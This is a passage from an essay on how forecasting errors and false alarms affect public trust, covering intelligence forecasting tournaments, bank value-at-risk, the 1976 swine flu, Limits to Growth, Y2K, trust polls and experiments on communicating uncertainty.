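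The agencies also had no overall record of accuracy to weigh against the Iraq failure. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, reported that many intelligence officials resisted measuring accuracy and preferred to review reports critically after the event. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many scholars and officials believe critics have generalised unfairly from a few famous mistakes, but nobody can show whether this is true because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates. A published record might have limited such criticism.

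### The forecasting tournaments

From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid five teams to compete in forecasting world events. It set about 100 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The questions had to be precise enough for a judge to determine the answer. Each team recruited volunteers, combined their probabilities and submitted daily forecasts, which an independent evaluator scored against the outcomes. The organisers compared the teams with a separate crowd, whose forecasts they averaged without weighting.

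Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment Project, which ran experiments inside a forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first year the project randomly assigned 2,246 people to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, and some worked in teams. Both the training and the teamwork improved accuracy.

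The term "superforecaster" comes from this project. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters, sixty people, into five separate teams. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they were due to luck, and the group beat everyone else by a wide margin. Its members also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

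The volunteers were generally well calibrated, though overconfident at the extremes. When they declared an outcome certain soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues note that people who are well calibrated in other fields, such as weather forecasters and expert bridge players, also get clear and repeated feedback. But some events surprised nearly everyone. In December 2011, for example, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled a question about lethal clashes at sea. The trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone.

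Tetlock's team won easily. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study, reports that the team's Brier score, on which lower is better, was more than 70% below the benchmark's. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the team's own figures as 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Part of the advantage came from how the team combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%.

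The data don't fully support a different, often repeated claim that superforecasters beat professional analysts with access to secrets by 30%. It appeared in a *Washington Post* column in 2013. The comparison was with a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where employees traded points on whether events would happen. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than this market on 139 questions. That method pooled ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, and they acknowledge that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

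Researchers also combined the crowds' forecasts in different ways. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of its forecasters' predictions did worse. The tournaments are therefore strong evidence that training and selecting forecasters and combining their predictions well improves accuracy, but weak evidence that amateurs know more than analysts.

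Comparing either crowd with ordinary intelligence reports is harder still, because the reports rarely contain numbers. In a 2018 study, five analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. The study found the classified market more accurate than the reports. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel 2019) disputed that conclusion. One difficulty is that the accuracy of the analysts' estimates was almost exactly proportional to the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the study may have measured the analysts' forecasting skill rather than the accuracy of the reports.

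### Does precision help?

The tournaments let researchers test the objection that numbers add only false detail to political judgement. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts as if the forecasters could use only vague terms, then scored them again. Under the official seven-term scale, for example, 47% became 50%.

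Rounding forecasts to three levels of confidence made the average Brier score 11.8% worse. Rounding to two levels, the most that phrases such as "we assess" can convey, made it 31.4% worse. Superforecasters' scores worsened far more because their original scores were so good. If the last digits had been noise, rounding should not have worsened the scores, and it might have improved them by restraining overconfident people.

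But the seven-term scale reduced accuracy by only 0.7% on average. For most forecasters, well-defined words captured nearly as much information as numbers. This is good evidence against "we assess" but a weak argument for replacing "likely" with 70%. The calculation assumes that readers know the official range for each word, so it leaves out a second advantage of numbers, which is that readers can understand them without knowing those ranges. Even the members of Kent's board disagreed about the meaning of a phrase they had written themselves.

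Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. For short-range questions, such fine distinctions measurably improve accuracy. But Friedman and colleagues point out that their volunteers were not a representative sample of analysts and that the average forecast looked only 76 days ahead. They found no sign that the benefit disappeared in the longer forecasts they studied, though their data can't show whether it holds over many years.

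### What the agencies did with the results

The agencies had paid for the research but hardly used it. Between 2010 and 2020, about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the classified market. One interviewee in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) put the number of finished estimates that cited them at only 10 to 20. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, which did not consider running a permanent service part of its job. Funding ended in 2020. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like Tetlock's in a finished report, though the agencies did circulate his team's training course.

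Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 current and former officials about why intelligence agencies made little use of forecasting platforms. Sixty per cent blamed bureaucratic politics, including the fact that analysts had no career incentive to use the forecasts, and 56% said that decision-makers had little interest in probabilities. About half thought people did not know how accurate the platforms were. Only 8% mentioned the platforms' opaque methods. The interviewers found many of these officials through their own contacts, so the percentages describe a small and unusually well-informed group.

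A good record was therefore not enough. Researchers had the many quick outcomes that made rain forecasts credible, and they published the results, but the people who could have used the forecasts had little to gain from being scored. According to the government's case study, analysts were more willing to give numbers anonymously.

### Value at risk

Banks did accept scoring, because regulators required it. Value at risk is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If a trading business has a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. From the late 1990s the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to work out how much capital they needed. Supervisors counted the days on which losses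 exceeded the figure and accepted up to four in 250 trading days. Ten or more meant the model was almost certainly wrong, and the bank had to hold more capital.

In 2007 the Swiss bank UBS had 29 days on which its trading losses exceeded its value-at-risk estimate. That August, Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the firm had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under the bell curve that many risk models assumed, not even one move of that size would be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Banks had estimated their risks from a few calm years, and many treated highly rated mortgage securities as nearly safe. They also had a reason not to look harder, because a lower risk estimate let them hold less capital.

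Even an accurate value at risk doesn't measure how much is lost on the worst days. Two portfolios that each lose more than $50 million on one day in 100 have the same value at risk, even if the first loses $60 million on those days and the second loses $2 billion. Their expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, would differ.

Regulators responded to the crisis with more modelling. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk calculation based on a period of severe losses. In 2012 it proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, and it adopted the change in 2016. If losses follow a bell curve, the new figure is almost identical to the old one (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), so it is noticeably higher only when extreme losses are larger than the curve predicts. National regulators have repeatedly postponed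 the new rules. The committee also trusted banks less than before, and in 2017 it limited how far their own models could reduce their capital requirements and stopped them from using such models for operational risks such as fraud. This fits Porter's account of officials who replace discretion with stricter calculation.

The committee adopted the new measure for reasons other than its track record, and it is harder to score than value at risk. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% amounts to about six days, too few for a reliable average. The committee therefore kept value at risk for checking the models, which is done by counting the days when losses exceed it. Even that test works best for ordinary losses. Before 2007 the banks had thousands of days of scored forecasts, but nearly all came from calm markets and were a poor guide to a crisis.

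## Case history: warnings that did not come true

Officials used body counts, early reactor figures and NASA's shuttle estimate to reassure the public. People who publish estimates of AI catastrophe are warning the public, so the closer precedents are warnings of disasters that did not happen.

A false alarm is harder to recognise than a false reassurance, which a disaster can expose in a day. The person who raised the alarm may not have given a date, and if they did and it passed quietly, the reason may be luck or the precautions that people took. False reassurance can kill people, while a false alarm wastes money and may lead people to ignore the next warning.

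### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had a swine flu related to the strain blamed for some 500,000 American deaths in 1918. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, and almost nobody under 50 was immune. But searches elsewhere found only cases caught from pigs. Experts were already expecting a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, had just argued in *The New York Times* that one came every eleven years, a pattern he drew from the outbreaks of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

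Neustadt and Fineberg wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) at the request of a later health secretary, Joseph Califano, and reconstructed the government's response from files and interviews. On 10 March the CDC's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance at between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting, because the figures were personal judgements and not scientific facts. They told Neustadt and Fineberg their figures only after the programme was over.

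The warning had no probability attached, and it grew stronger as it passed to more senior officials. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that it was greater than zero, and that no politician could later admit to having done nothing because the odds were low. That morning he wrote to the budget director, "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976." The advisers had made no such projection. Mathews's figure was the 1918 death toll, doubled because the population had doubled since then.

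For a million people to die, the virus had to both spread and be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was one in 2,500, and the expected number of deaths was 400. If each had a 20% chance, the expected number was 40,000. Even the lower figure might have justified making a vaccine, particularly since a milder pandemic was more likely. But the gap between the two estimates shows how much depended on learning whether the virus was still spreading.

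One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff made the serious argument that waiting was risky because a shot took two weeks to work and air travellers could carry the virus across the country faster than that. The manufacturers also needed an immediate order because they grew vaccine in eggs. Sencer therefore asked for a single decision to make the vaccine and give it to everyone.

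Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. On 16 December officials stopped the programme because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill, seemed unusually common among vaccinated people. The vaccine cannot explain why the virus disappeared, since nobody outside the trials received it until months after the outbreak ended. The alarm was wrong, though a 10% chance of a pandemic would have been a reasonable estimate in March.

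Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors, journalists, members of Congress and officials overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a "fiasco" or the like. They thought the effect on the general public was small and perhaps even good, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time, but they added that "nobody has good information" on this. The programme also had problems besides the missing pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which suggested to people that something was wrong with the vaccine.

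Califano dismissed Sencer in 1977, so Sencer had a reputation to defend. He and Millar, a CDC colleague, write that the agency deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic when it presented the threat. But Sencer's memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprinted, listed the 1918 death toll among its opening facts.

After the affair, officials still planned for pandemics and journalists still predicted them. Until 1976, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, the government had mostly waited for a new virus to appear before planning. In July 2005, when bird flu was causing alarm, a *New York Times* editorial noted that 37 years had passed since the last pandemic and that "by historic patterns" another might be due. This was a looser version of the argument Kilbourne had made in the same newspaper. The government's draft pandemic plan told officials to make clear what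 they did not know, which is close to what Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. Sencer and Millar concluded more boldly that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, also stood by his advice to vaccinate at once.

A different swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, and commentators quickly compared it with 1976. *Flu's Fine Line* (Government Executive, 2009) compared President Obama's position with President Ford's. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found that the government's messages about the new vaccine did not match the public's view of its safety, although officials had studied the earlier failure carefully. Distrust left over from 1976 could explain the mismatch, but so could ordinary worry about a new vaccine. If memories of 1976 were responsible,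 older people should have been more suspicious than people born after 1976 with similar health risks, but an analysis of news coverage cannot test that.

### The Limits to Growth, 1972

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues at MIT gave a warning with a much longer deadline. The Club of Rome, a private group of 75 people worried about the world's future, had commissioned them to build World3, a computer model of the world economy that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

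In the "standard run", which continued past trends, mining and drilling take 5% of industrial capital until about half of the resources are gone. Their share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources are left. That leaves too little capital for everything else, so food and medical care decline, and population falls sharply around the middle of the 21st century. Practically unlimited resources, doubled farm yields and a 75% cut in pollution only delayed the collapse by some decades. The model stayed stable when population and industrial capital also stopped growing.

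Critics accused the *Limits to Growth* team of crying wolf as soon as the book appeared, before any of its predictions could have failed. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes a launch for 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution, backed by a public relations firm. The technical report containing the equations came out two and a half years later, and until then most scientists could not check the model that had made headlines.

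Economists led the criticism of *The Limits to Growth*. Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) reviewed the book harshly in *The New York Times*, and Ross later said that it fell short of decent standards of scholarship. Nordhaus (1992) set out the main economic objection in *Lethal Model 2*, a review of the team's 1992 sequel. Whether a scarce input eventually limits the whole economy depends on how easily producers can replace it and how quickly technology reduces the need for it. Meadows and colleagues had assumed fixed relationships between inputs and output, and Nordhaus complained that twenty years of new science had barely changed them.

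Many later critics wrongly said that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted collapse by 2000. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found this mistake in journals, schoolbooks and a report by the United Nations Environment Programme. Some of the critics had relied on a table of how long minerals would last, quoting the column for known reserves and ignoring the one that allowed for larger reserves.

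*The Limits to Growth* said that, if growth trends continued, the "most probable result" was a sudden and uncontrollable decline. Defenders reply that the book's runs were scenarios, and it did describe its graphs as "not exact predictions". But the statement about the most probable result was a conditional forecast. Readers were entitled to treat it as one, and they were wrong only about the date.

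Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Part of the fit was luck, because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model and the two errors cancelled out in total population. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used data up to 2019 and a newer version of the model. The two closest scenarios no longer included the standard run, and only one of them ended in a sharp collapse. The scenarios separate mainly after 2020, so agreement with earlier data is a weak test of them. A decade without a catastrophe would likewise be a weak test of a long-range estimate of AI catastrophe.

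*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel 2023) adjusted the model's inputs to match recent data and still got overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. Refitting a model to past data makes it match that data, so this adds little support. In the basic scenario of the 1992 sequel, food per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. That result has clearly failed, because food per person has risen.

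Turner suspects that false claims about the book helped to discredit it and partly explain why governments ignored its advice. He does not measure this effect, and governments had other reasons to avoid a policy of ending growth. Nordhaus, one of the book's harshest critics, warned readers not to conclude from earlier false cries of wolf that the woods were safe. He thought the book's model had failed, but he took global warming seriously and did not dismiss environmental warnings in general.

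### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid credit card. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that most affected industries had started repairs too late and that smaller firms were focused on other problems. That September, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* that the committee feared breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and some oil-producing countries, and possibly a mild downturn in the United States.

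The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, including $8.5 billion of federal money. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee's final report, listed delayed Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption anywhere. The committee judged that the spending had been necessary. Robin Lee, a Harvard student, replied in the university newspaper that Italy had spent far less and done just fine.

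If a warning persuades people to remove a danger, nothing happens and the warning looks false. Its critics and defenders can then cite the same outcome as evidence. US Surgeon General Leroy Burney saw this difficulty in 1957, as a flu pandemic approached, and told state health officers to expect criticism for doing either too much or too little (Dowdle, 2006, *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*).

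An invented example shows why investigators look for people who did not prepare. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the computer threat is serious. If it is serious, a company that made repairs has a 90% chance of getting through New Year with no trouble, and a company that did not has a 20% chance. If the threat is not serious, no company has trouble. Learning that a company with repairs had no trouble should lower your estimate only to about 47%, but learning that a company without repairs had no trouble should lower it to about 17%.

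Italy would therefore be strong evidence for the sceptics only if it was as exposed as the United States. A company that had hardly any computers and repaired none of them might have an 80% chance of a quiet New Year even if the threat is serious. That outcome should lower a 50% estimate that the threat is serious only to 44%. The Senate committee argued that countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia relied less on computers. They could also use American software tools and copy other countries' fixes, which made late repairs cheaper. Some organisations turned their clocks back or switched to manual operation, so low spending did not mean they had done nothing.

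The outcomes are also hard to count. The official international website showed no incidents in 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, although reliable news services had reported some there. In *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the Deseret News quoted the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. His committee had an interest in this explanation because it had pressed for preparations for nearly two years, but it admitted that it was surprised by the mild results abroad.

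Direct tests give a better answer for one part of the Y2K threat, the chips embedded in machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail. After testing in the last months of 1999, analysts put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The sceptics were right about chips, and engineers knew it before the deadline. The evidence is less clear for ordinary software, where programmers found and corrected many faults. Most likely, the repairs prevented a good deal of expensive trouble and the worst predictions were exaggerated, but nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was wasted.

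Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*, from 2009, found that no government, private or academic body had investigated the question since the Senate committee. Its writer thought that people who had worried about the problem "slouched away in shame". The claim that the episode damaged the credibility of later warnings about computers rests on anecdotes and impressions like this one. The Senate committee believed instead that executives now took computer failures more seriously, but it had no survey to support this either. It named hacking and attacks on infrastructure as the next danger. Y2K was a single event, whereas forecasters issue tornado warnings often enough for researchers to compare places with many false alarms and places with few.

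## Surveys and experiments: what errors do to trust

Case histories can show what officials did after a number failed, but rarely what the public came to believe. American pollsters first asked about trust in government in 1958, early enough to cover the Vietnam War and every later American failure described so far. Experiments test the effect of an error more directly, because the researchers decide who sees it.

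### Trust in government since 1958

To measure trust in government, pollsters usually ask Americans how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Bell (2025) compiled the answers in *Public Trust in Government* for the Pew Research Center. In October 1964, before American combat units went to Vietnam, 77% answered "just about always" or "most of the time". The share fell to 65% in December 1966, 62% in October 1968, 53% in October 1972 and 36% in December 1974, four months after President Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal. It recovered for a while in the 1980s and again after the attacks of September 2001, but was 17% in September 2025.

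These dates do not fit the idea that false body counts caused the fall in trust. If the counts lost credibility at a particular moment, it was during the Tet Offensive of early 1968. But trust had already dropped 12 points by the end of 1966, and it dropped only 3 more over the period that included Tet. The steepest fall, 17 points in about two years, came during Watergate, when most American troops had already left Vietnam and inflation was climbing above 10%. Bell names the war, the scandal and the economy as causes, and polls taken two years apart cannot separate their effects.

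Party loyalty affected the answers too. In 1966, with Johnson in office, 71% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the government. In 1970, under Nixon, 52% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans did. Although MACV was still counting bodies, Republicans had become more trusting, presumably because their party had won the White House.

Later failures left hardly any trace in the series.

| Event | Trust in government before | Trust in government after |
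|---|---|---|
| Officials stop swine flu vaccination, December 1976 | 33% (October 1976) | 35% (April 1977) |
| NRC disowns its reactor summary, then Three Mile Island, early 1979 | 29% (December 1978) | 30% (November 1979) |
| Challenger breaks up, January 1986 | 42% (earlier that month) | 40% (September 1986) |
| The year 2000 arrives quietly | 30% (October 1999) | 40% (February 2000) |

Small differences between such polls mean little. In September 2002 two organisations finished polls two days apart and got 38% and 46%. The jump in 2000 also comes from comparing two different pollsters. The question is broad, too, since someone could stop believing NASA's safety figures and still think that Washington usually does the right thing. The series is decent evidence that these failures did not turn Americans against their government in general, but it could easily miss a loss of faith in official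 estimates.

### Scientists, reactors and statisticians

According to Mills and St. Clair (2025), in *The Strange New Politics of Science*, Americans have had more confidence in science than in the media or the federal government for half a century, but their confidence in science has recently fallen. Pew found that 87% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in autumn 2023 and 76% a year later. During the pandemic, some forecasts of deaths were badly wrong and health officials reversed their advice on masks, but politicians were also fighting over lockdowns and vaccines. Republicans lost far more confidence than Democrats did. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that trust and distrust have both grown because of polarisation and a poor understanding of how science works. If wrong forecasts had been the main cause, supporters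 of the two parties would probably have reacted more alike, unless each side noticed only the errors that suited it.

Almost no survey asks what people think of numbers. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* describes a partial exception, a YouGov poll of 2,025 people in England in November 2020. It asked how confident they were in the accuracy of scientific findings and how much they trusted scientific information on the virus. Trust in that information was generally lower than people said it had been in March, but they gave both answers in November, so the comparison depends on their memory of March.

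Support for nuclear power fell sharply around the time the NRC disowned the reactor study's summary in January 1979. CBS News polls found 69% of Americans in favour of building more plants in July 1977 and 46% in April 1979. But the April poll came just after the accident at Three Mile Island, when pregnant women and small children had left the area on the governor's advice. *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a reactor accident, had opened twelve days before the accident. The pollsters also asked about power plants, not about the study's figures. Support fell again after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and has since recovered, reaching 61% in a Gallup poll in 2025. Worries about climate change and electricity supply explain the recovery better than greater trust in accident probabilities does.

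People can also distrust a government and trust its statisticians. In surveys by Britain's National Centre for Social Research, more than four in five people with an opinion have said they trust figures from the Office for National Statistics, the official statistical agency, though a large minority felt unable to judge. In recent Ipsos polls, only about one Briton in ten trusted politicians to tell the truth. Such a large gap would be hard to explain if one failed official number damaged trust in all the others.

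To isolate the effect of one failure on trust, a pollster would have to ask the same people before and after it how much they trusted the failed figure and others, and compare their answers with those of people who had never heard of the failure. Nobody did this for Vietnam, Three Mile Island or the shuttle.

### The road-salting game

Experiments assign people at random to see an error or not, so outside events such as scandals and elections affect both groups equally. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her student Jared LeClerc had students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the game, which lasted 120 imaginary winter days. Each day players saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't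 salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $6,000, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of frost was above one in six. Players rated their trust in the forecasts during the game and could win a few real dollars by playing well.

The 304 players were in four groups. One saw only a temperature forecast. Two also saw the chance of frost, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The last got a computer's recommendation to salt or not. The forecasts missed by 3.3°F on average in one half of the game and by 6.5°F in the other.

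Among players who started with the accurate half, the choices of those who saw a percentage cost on average $223 a day more than the best possible choices, compared with $330 for those who saw only a temperature. Players who saw a percentage also trusted the forecasts more, at 2.6 on a five-point scale against 2.1. When the forecasts got worse, their decisions worsened less. But trust fell in every group, and LeClerc found no significant difference in how far it fell. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) published this line of work as *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, a title that is accurate at least for decisions.

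The order of the two halves also mattered. Among players who saw the bad forecasts first, stating the odds made no significant difference to decisions or trust. These players later rated their trust in the accurate forecasts at 2.4, compared with 2.9 among players who had seen the accurate forecasts first. That gap is about half a standard deviation, a medium effect by the conventions of psychology. The early errors lowered people's trust in later, better forecasts from the same source.

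Players who got the computer's advice gave up on it after only about three days on average. In the accurate half, it told them to salt on 42 nights out of 60, and there was no frost on 25 of those nights. The advice was still correct, because a $1,000 precaution against a $6,000 loss is worth taking even when the chance of frost is only one in five. A perfect adviser would recommend salting on every such night, and about 80% of those warnings would be false alarms.

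LeClerc tested false alarms directly in a second experiment with 388 students, published as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). The penalty was now $5,000, so salting made financial sense at a 20% chance of frost. Different versions of the computer recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance. From the most cautious version to the least, the share of warnings that proved false fell from 68% to 53%, and trust at the end of each imaginary month rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. The cry-wolf effect was therefore small. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as some meteorologists have proposed, had no significant effect on trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. Printing the chance of frost beside the advice improved decisions and made people follow the advice more often. More than half the warnings were false even in the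 best condition, so the experiment did not test how people respond to an adviser that is usually right.

A forecaster can also lose trust by changing a forecast. In experiments for another Washington dissertation, Burgeno had people use a series of snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. In the published results, changes from one forecast to the next reduced trust somewhat, but inaccuracy reduced it more, so a forecaster who hides new information to seem consistent risks losing more trust than they would by revising the forecast.

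The players in the salting game were psychology students with an average age of 19. Joslyn (2021) sums up the research programme in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* and reports that the benefits of stated odds extend to a broad range of people and do not depend on higher education.

### Ranges and vague warnings

Official figures usually reach the public without any sign of how uncertain they are. Many scientists and journalists fear that admitting uncertainty would make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text about, for example, British unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range, such as a fall in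 unemployment of 116,000 "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)". Others were told in words that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

In the pooled experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure slightly (*d* = −0.15, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations), and the vague sentence lowered it much more (*d* = −0.55). About 56% of people who saw the figure alone trusted it more than the average person who saw the range did, and about 71% trusted it more than the average person who saw the vague sentence. Giving a range barely changed trust in the people who produced the figure. Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty either.

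In two of the experiments, the researchers also asked participants to rate government statistics in general, and those ratings did not change significantly. These are among the few direct measurements of whether doubt about one number spreads to others. The result is reassuring, but the doubt came from an honest admission, not a mistake.

The team then repeated the test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article on unemployment answered a short survey. Readers who saw the rate as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it less certain but trusted it about as much as readers who saw no range. On average they rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7. BBC readers who agree to answer a survey about unemployment figures may view statisticians more favourably than most people do.

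Later studies have mostly agreed. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries in the spring of 2020 about the share of Covid patients in their seventies who needed hospital care. Giving a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared the current number of daily deaths with a forecast for the following week. People given the bare figure or a range saw the forecast as less certain than the current number, but they trusted it no less. Most of the other experiments on ranges used facts about the present, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe are forecasts.

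Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of the 28, 23 found no effect in either direction. An average of zero may conceal opposite reactions. In the British experiments, people hostile to immigration trusted the migration figures less from the start, but showing them a range affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) reported a different result in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They had predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust most among people who already agreed with the evidence, because it weakens a claim they like.

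### When bad news follows

In these studies nobody learned that the figure had been wrong. Batteux and colleagues went a step further.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, gave 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well Covid vaccines worked, then gave both groups conflicting information. Willingness to be vaccinated fell more in the group that had read the confident version (*d* = 0.34), and so did trust in the government.

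*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports an experiment with a larger sample of 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Participants were given an estimate of an imaginary vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and some were also given a range. The range did not significantly reduce confidence or willingness to have the vaccine. When participants were then shown new data that were worse than the estimate but just inside the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who had seen only the estimate. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with 800 people, in which a health authority denied a link between a vaccine and heart inflammation and the finding was later overturned. Admitting uncertainty at the start protected trust in the authority.

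The American study *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five experiments with more than 6,000 people. Emphasising the uncertainty of Covid projections reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down could win support in the short term, but later reversals could cancel that gain or even reduce trust in science. A politician who needs support quickly might therefore rationally overstate the certainty of projections and leave a successor to deal with the loss of trust.

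All these experiments were about Covid and measured how people reacted, within one sitting, to statements on a screen. Stedtnitz and colleagues also chose bad news that fell inside the range. The panel that reviewed the 1975 reactor study thought the study's range was too narrow, and a range that is too narrow may not protect the credibility of whoever gives it. If the outcome falls outside the range, that person could look worse than someone who gave no range.

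### Advice from models and advisers

People seem to forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's. In five experiments for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. One task was to predict how well MBA students would do from their applications. People who had watched the model make forecasts, errors included, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

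In later experiments, the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers even slightly. People do not start out distrusting models. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. The aversion seems to come from seeing models make errors. This gives some reason to expect that a public failure would damage trust in a calculated accident probability more than trust in an expert's opinion.

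Celia Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 paper *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports eleven studies in which 4,806 people made predictions after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability, a range or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain. This fits the British results on ranges and vague sentences.

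### Tornado warnings

The American tornado belt is the best place outside the laboratory to look for a cry-wolf effect. About three-quarters of the Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. Forecasters accept this many false alarms because they would otherwise miss more tornadoes. LeClerc notes that the share of tornadoes that came with a warning rose from 25% to 75% between 1986 and 2004.

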